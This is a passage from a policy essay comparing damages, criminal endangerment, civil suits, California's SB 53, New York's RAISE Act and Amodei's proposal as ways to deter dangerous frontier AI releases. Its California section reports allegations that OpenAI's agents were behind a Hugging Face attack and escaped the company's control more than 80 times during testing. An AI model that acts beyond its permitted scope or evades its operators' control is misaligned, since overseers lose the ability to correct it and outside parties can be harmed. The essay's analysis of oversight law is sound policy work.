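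This depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, punitive damages probably won't motivate developers to prevent the most extreme harms. Cedar's attack would cost five times what Cedar owns, so ten near misses per catastrophe might be enough for Cedar, but not for a model that could kill a billion people.

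American courts might not allow such awards anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Judges can consider harm that nearly happened, but billions in damages for a hack that cost its victim $10 million would far exceed the usual awards.

The choice of civil rule also matters when a company could go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. The safer way carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. If the developer must pay for damage however careful it was, either disaster would take everything it has, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule, it has some reason to be careful, because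 it might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment may be even less careful, because a risky new model could earn enough to save it.

### What a criminal penalty adds

A bankrupt company can't pay a criminal fine either, but the penalty for endangerment doesn't depend on an attack taking place. Suppose a prosecutor has a one in five chance of convicting Cedar over the release itself. A fine of $150 million would add $30 million to Cedar's expected costs, making the $30 million safeguard worth buying. The ordinary $5,000 fine would add $1,000. A civil penalty of $150 million for creating the danger would have the same effect and be easier to obtain.

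Executives can often get their company or its insurer to pay damages for them, but they have to serve a prison sentence themselves. An executive who would accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing shareholders' money might not accept the same chance of a year in jail.

Civil law can reach executives to some extent. The Florida Attorney General's Office is asking a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in its civil case. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make officers and directors personally pay for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent evaluators. That would give them a strong reason to hire evaluators, though few executives could pay for more than a small part of a $100 billion disaster.

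### Does punishment deter companies?

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of several dozen studies to compare five kinds of measures: laws, punishments, milder actions by regulators, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Most measures had a small effect or none distinguishable from chance. Punishment alone did not reliably reduce offending. Mixtures worked most consistently, and regular inspections combined with advice or education also looked promising.

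This is modest evidence against relying on prosecution alone. The studies defined corporate crime in different ways, and they mostly covered offences such as pollution, which companies commit often enough for researchers to count. A dangerous frontier release is a rare decision by one of a few very rich companies. Executives also seldom go to prison for corporate crimes, so there is little data on whether the threat of prison deters them. The review doesn't rule out that it would deter AI developers, but a legislator shouldn't assume so.

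### What developers might stop doing

Prosecution could also make releases more dangerous, because companies that fear it may avoid looking for faults. Ramakrishnan explains that in a civil case, a test report can help an injured person prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. The report would be at least as useful to a prosecutor. A lawyer at Birch might therefore advise the staff to discuss alarming results by telephone, or not to run the test.

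Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for most products. Regulators often push makers of other dangerous products to test them, and society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their own models can do. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring tests, but if the law sets only a minimum, companies still have a reason not to go beyond it.

A criminal investigation can also make it harder to find out what went wrong. An American company has no constitutional right to withhold records because they are incriminating, but its employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. If only one engineer understands why a safeguard failed, the public may need that engineer's explanation more than a conviction.

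Careful developers might leave a market with such an offence, as Meta and Italian lawyers have warned. The companies most likely to leave are those whose managers take the danger seriously, because managers who sincerely see no risk are not reckless. If the careful companies left, customers would have to buy from the others. I doubt many would leave a market as large as the United States over a misdemeanour, but a small state with a heavy prison sentence could well lose a product.

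Prosecutors may also lack the expertise to judge an AI model's safeguards. They can hire experts, but the people who know most about frontier models tend to be the developers' current or former employees. Ramakrishnan suspects that many of the former employees still own shares in the companies. The outside organisations that test models rely on developers for access, so they have a reason to avoid offending them. A civil claimant has the same difficulty finding expert witnesses but doesn't have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

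### What happened when prosecutors charged air traffic controllers

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility when its pilots saw a tug pulling a Boeing 747 across the runway. They abandoned the take-off and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The Dutch air traffic control organisation, LVNL (2024), writes that the number of its safety reports "tumbled" after the convictions. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, put the reduction at 50 per cent.

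This is the best measurement available, but it comes from a single case, which LVNL calls one of the only reported cases of its kind. LVNL also had an interest in the result, because its own controllers were the defendants and it wanted the law changed. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean more danger, although unreported problems are hard to fix.

Houtman's 2009 thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, uses 57 interviews, 35 questionnaires and 165 accident reports to study the same conflict. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining air traffic control. He found that pilots and controllers often talked openly to the police without a lawyer, even when this incriminated them, and became much more guarded once they understood the risk. He also linked heavier use of criminal law to less willingness to report in some fields.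 Most of this evidence is self-reported attitudes, so it can't show how many reports were lost.

FlightGlobal describes a doctoral study by the law professor Sofia Michaelides-Mateou and the airline captain Andreas Mateou, which found that prosecutions damage flight safety and don't deter mistakes. A Swiss court convicted an air traffic controller in March 2019 over an incident at Zurich Airport that injured nobody, the third such conviction in a year. Shahidi (2019) warned in *Criminalizing Accidents and Incidents Threatens Aviation Safety* that such cases could discourage people from sharing safety information.

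The Dutch government responded by protecting people who report. Under the arrangement LVNL describes, prosecutors don't charge someone over an unintentional breach that they know about only from that person's report, unless there was gross negligence. If they bring a charge, they can't use the report as evidence against its author, though they can use it against other people. They also need a judge's permission to obtain material from a company's internal safety investigation. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the investigation and prosecution of civil aviation occurrences* (2020) extended the protection to voluntary reports.

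Article 5.3 of the Dutch Aviation Act creates a broad endangerment offence. Houtman complained that it set no standard and could apply to almost anything people do in aviation. In 2011 the public prosecutor promised the industry that it would be used only as a last resort. By 2024 there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years, and LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, said that its reporting culture had become excellent.

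This evidence doesn't show how an endangerment offence would affect AI developers. A controller makes a mistake in seconds, usually while trying to keep people safe, and nobody can be deterred from a mistake they don't know they are making. Birch's managers, by contrast, had weeks to read the test results and decide what to do. The controller who reports an incident may also be the person prosecutors would charge, whereas at Birch the tester who finds the fault is not the executive who approves the release.

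The Dutch rule would suit that division of work quite well. It would stop a prosecutor from using the tester's report against the tester, but not against the executive who read it and released the chatbot anyway. That would give the executive a reason to discourage testing, so the rule would have to come with a duty to test.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents is the clearest example of a state acting against an AI danger before anyone has been physically hurt. Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI much earlier, about a month after the company disclosed the attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

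California's first claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms or threatens a whole community. The state also sues under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. OpenAI allegedly told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

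California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also asks for civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. Eighty losses of control would bring at most $200,000. If each of a million misled customers counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, far more than any ordinary fine for reckless endangerment.

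Bonta's case is easier to prove than a crime. The state has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. A judge alone decides the unfair competition claim, so the state doesn't need twelve jurors to agree. Danger to computer networks can count even if it threatens nobody's life. To prove the claim about misleading statements, the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what happened in its tests, without estimating the chance that an agent would kill someone.

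The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses. The state didn't have to prove that the paint had poisoned any particular child, but it did have to prove that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI also acted knowingly. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers, reasoning that the law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products. A California judge doesn't have to follow that decision, but OpenAI can cite it.

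Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. That is close to a rule against endangerment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a criminal trial, this reply might raise doubt that OpenAI had grossly departed from how a law-abiding company would act. It is a weaker answer to a request for a court order, because the state could seek the same order against the other labs.

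States can also have trouble getting information in civil cases. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A judge can compel the company to produce more. But a state can stop a release through a civil case only if it learns about the danger in time, and Cedar could publish its weights before the attorney general heard of them.

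### The reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to give officials that information earlier. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a frontier model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

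Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn officials about catastrophic dangers, and it forbids materially false statements about those dangers. The maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer such as Anthropic, which earns that much in about eight minutes.

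New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to SB 53, and it now also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish their safety plans. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law appears to have dropped that ban.

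If Cedar has enough revenue to be covered by both laws, it could describe the 1 in 2,000 risk accurately, publish its weights the same day, and still comply. A prosecutor or civil claimant would at least have Cedar's report as a written record of what it knew. But a company that expects its report to become evidence will write as little as the law allows.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

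This is a considerable change from Anthropic's position in 2024. In a letter about SB 1047, quoted by Weil, the company asked California to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Ramakrishnan also changed his mind. In 2024 he thought detailed AI regulation might be premature and favoured building on tort law, but by 2026 he thought rules that apply before harm were urgently needed because dangerous capabilities were emerging.

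Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so Anthropic might gain from expensive rules. The risk is real, and van der Merwe and colleagues mention it as a reason to keep civil claims alongside regulation, since a company can influence one agency more easily than many courts.

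But a rule isn't wrong just because a company has an interest in it. Legislators could limit the danger Sacks describes by applying the law only to the most capable models, funding evaluators through a levy on developers, and having the government choose who does the testing. A new company with a small model would then have little reason to object.

Amodei's blocking power would apply before a model exists, which is useful because developers can lose control of models they never release. But some dangers appear only when testers examine the finished model. To stop Cedar, the government would also need the power to block a release. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, according to Barmann.

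### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Does it act before harm? | Can it stop a release? | Does it encourage disclosure? | Can it reach published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Only through the threat of paying later | No | No, because test results become evidence | No, but victims can sue the developer after an attack |
| Prosecution for reckless endangerment | Yes, once the release creates the danger | Only by frightening the managers | No, unless the law protects reports | No, but a court can punish the developer |
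| Nuisance and unfair competition suits | Yes | Yes, if the state learns of it in time | Partly, because a judge can order a company to produce records | Only copies held by companies the court can order to delete them |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes, within limits | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | It can block training, and could block releases if extended | Yes, because outsiders do some of the testing | No |

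Once strangers have copied Cedar's weights, no court can recover every copy. A legislature could make it a crime to possess the file, as the United Kingdom has done with software for making child abuse images. Banning possession of a general-purpose model would make criminals of thousands of harmless researchers and businesses, and a terrorist would probably ignore the ban. A court can still order the developer to pay damages after an attack, even if somebody has modified the model, although Weil accepts that some effects of publishing weights are too indirect for a lawsuit. For example, an open model might help rivals catch up and lead another company to rush out something dangerous.

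The important decision about open weights therefore comes before publication, but a court order the week after release could still prevent most of the harm from a hosted model like Birch's chatbot.

### Keeping criminal penalties for defiance and lies

A legislature could use criminal law only to enforce the other tools. Suppose Cedar must let outside evaluators test its model before publishing the weights, and they find that it can correct a chemist's mistakes in making a nerve agent. The regulator orders Cedar to wait, and Cedar can ask a judge to review the order quickly. If Cedar's managers publish the weights anyway, a prosecutor needs to prove only that they knew of the order and disobeyed it, and the jury doesn't have to decide whether a 1 in 2,000 risk is substantial.

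Lying to the regulator should also be a crime, as it is under the United Kingdom's law on self-driving cars, because it is comparatively easy to prove. Under US federal law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency already carries up to five years in prison. In California, a person who wilfully disobeys a court order can be jailed for contempt, but false statements under SB 53 carry only a civil penalty.

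This approach would avoid most of the problems that aviation had. Employees who honestly reported a fault would be safe unless they had been grossly negligent, and managers would not face prison over a bad test result unless they hid it or defied an order. The approach also fits the finding by Schell-Busey and colleagues that a mixture of measures works better than punishment alone, though nobody has tried this mixture on AI developers.

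The weak point is the regulator, which might approve a lethal model by mistake or block a useful one for months. Victims of an approved model could still sue its developer, unless the legislature had made approval a complete defence. If the regulator were slow, Birch could also report its chatbot's fault honestly on a Friday morning and release the chatbot that afternoon, before anyone could forbid it. A compulsory waiting period would prevent this. Without one, a prosecutor who wanted to charge Birch would still need an endangerment offence.
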